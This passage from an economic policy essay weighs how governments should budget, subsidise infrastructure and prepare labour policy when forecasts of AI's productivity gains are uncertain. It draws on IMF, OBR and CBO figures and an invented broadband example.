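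The IMF is more concerned with investment. In January it raised its forecast for global GDP growth in 2026 to 3.3%, partly because of the AI boom (The Express Tribune, *IMF forecasts 2026 global GDP growth at 3.3%*). After war in the Middle East raised energy prices, the IMF lowered the forecast to 3.1% in its *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* (2026) and listed a reassessment of AI's productivity among the main risks. By July it thought AI investment was cushioning the world economy against the war (Asoodani, 2026, *AI investment cushions global economy against war shocks, says IMF*).

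The IMF warns that competition could drive down AI companies' profits even if the technology delivers its productivity gains. Investment would then fall, and share prices could drop abruptly. Productivity forecasts leave out this case, so a government could correctly predict AI's long-run effect and still face a recession in the meantime.

### Matching the rule to the decision

A government can plan around a single best estimate, prepare for several scenarios, or commit money in stages and continue only if agreed conditions are met. The right choice depends mostly on how much harm an overestimate or an underestimate would cause, and on whether the government can change course later.

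Budgets need a single number. British law requires the OBR to judge whether the government will meet its targets, which are set for a particular year. Budgets should use the discounted estimate for the ordinary regime, 0.72 in the example, not the average of 1.15. Suppose taxes take 40% of output and a government commits itself to the spending that 1.15 points would pay for. In the ordinary regime, the economy after ten years would be 7.4% larger than without AI instead of 12.1%, and the government would be short by about 1.9% of GDP a year. That would happen nine times out of ten. In the tenth case, the government would have far more revenue than planned and could spend it then.

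Raising spending later is much easier than cutting it. The OBR notes that since 2022, British governments have repeatedly delayed their plans to reduce borrowing. A windfall from AI may also be smaller than it looks, because the CBO expects faster productivity growth to help keep interest rates above their average of the past decade. American federal debt is 101% of GDP, so if rates rose by half a percentage point, annual interest payments would eventually rise by about 0.5% of GDP.

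Infrastructure subsidies are well suited to commitments made in stages. In the invented broadband country, the government could connect the first half of homes, where the benefit exceeds the cost under both estimates, and connect the third quarter only if the measured benefit exceeded the cost of 130. If the benefit really were 300, the remaining homes would wait some years for a network that was worth its cost. That delay seems acceptable when a mistake would leave a government with an expensive network that few people use.

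The same reasoning applies to public money for data centres or computing. It applies more strongly if the subsidy buys chips, because AI is getting cheaper so quickly that a government may get much more for the same money by buying next year. Power lines don't get cheaper like this and take years to build, so the case for starting early is stronger for them.

A trigger works only if the government writes it down in advance, somebody independent measures it, and the effect has had time to appear. Stopping the American rural loans after the first null result could have been a mistake. Productivity statistics would make a poor trigger because they can be revised, as Britain's were. The share of firms using AI in their core business is easier to track. Endres complained that nobody had studied the results in Australia. Governments could avoid this by building evaluation into the programme, which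 a staged rollout like Norway's makes possible.

Scenarios are well suited to preparing for rapid change. The average is misleading here because hardly any policy is designed for 1.15 points of extra growth. Suppose a plan to support workers through sudden job losses costs 1 to prepare, and being unprepared in the fast regime would cost 20. At a 10% chance of that regime, the expected loss from being unprepared is 2, so the plan is worth having even though the government will most likely never use it. At a 4% chance, the expected loss is 0.8, so the plan isn't worth having. The calculation needs only rough estimates of the probability and the damage, and a better estimate of ordinary productivity growth would hardly change it.

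The official scenarios are less useful for this than they could be. The OBR's upside scenario for productivity, written before the current forecast, was only 0.3 points a year above its central one. In April, CBO (2026) published four economic scenarios that would add $166 billion to $379 billion to deficits over ten years, compared with a projected total of $24.4 trillion. These variations are sensible for a budget, but they would not help a labour ministry decide what to do if AI began to replace office workers within a few years.

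The broadband estimates looked much weaker after ten more years of research, which is a reason to wait for better evidence. For some decisions, waiting also does little harm. A central bank can change interest rates at its next meeting, so it can follow the data on AI without committing to a forecast.

For most other decisions, the main objection comes from AI Frontiers. Governments still write budgets, set pensions and revise tax codes, and each decision implicitly relies on some forecast. A ministry that leaves AI out of its plans is assuming a gain of zero. The article also argues against averaging the extreme forecasts, and recommends that governments watch for evidence of which mechanism is operating. If copywriters' pay falls while nurses and teachers keep theirs, AI is probably limited to easier tasks. If pay gaps between occupations narrow as AI spreads, and faster than retraining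 could explain, AI is reaching harder tasks. Adoption in health care would show whether regulation is holding AI back, and patents per dollar of research would show whether AI is speeding up discovery.

These signs are worth following, but some have the same weakness as the broadband data. Pay gaps also change with migration, minimum wages and the business cycle, so a narrowing gap would not by itself show that AI was the cause. Researchers would need years to separate the explanations.

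The strongest reason not to wait for confirmation is how long it takes. The first World Bank estimate appeared in 2009, the replication in 2012 and a thorough correction for publication selection in 2015, and economists still disagree about the size of broadband's effect. Britain's statisticians did not revise their account of productivity growth in the 2010s until 2026. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI could replace the best researchers in 2027, the fast regime would be under way long before anyone could confirm it in the growth statistics. Plans for unemployment support and retraining take time to write and pass into law, and preparing them commits a government to very little if the change turns out to be slow.
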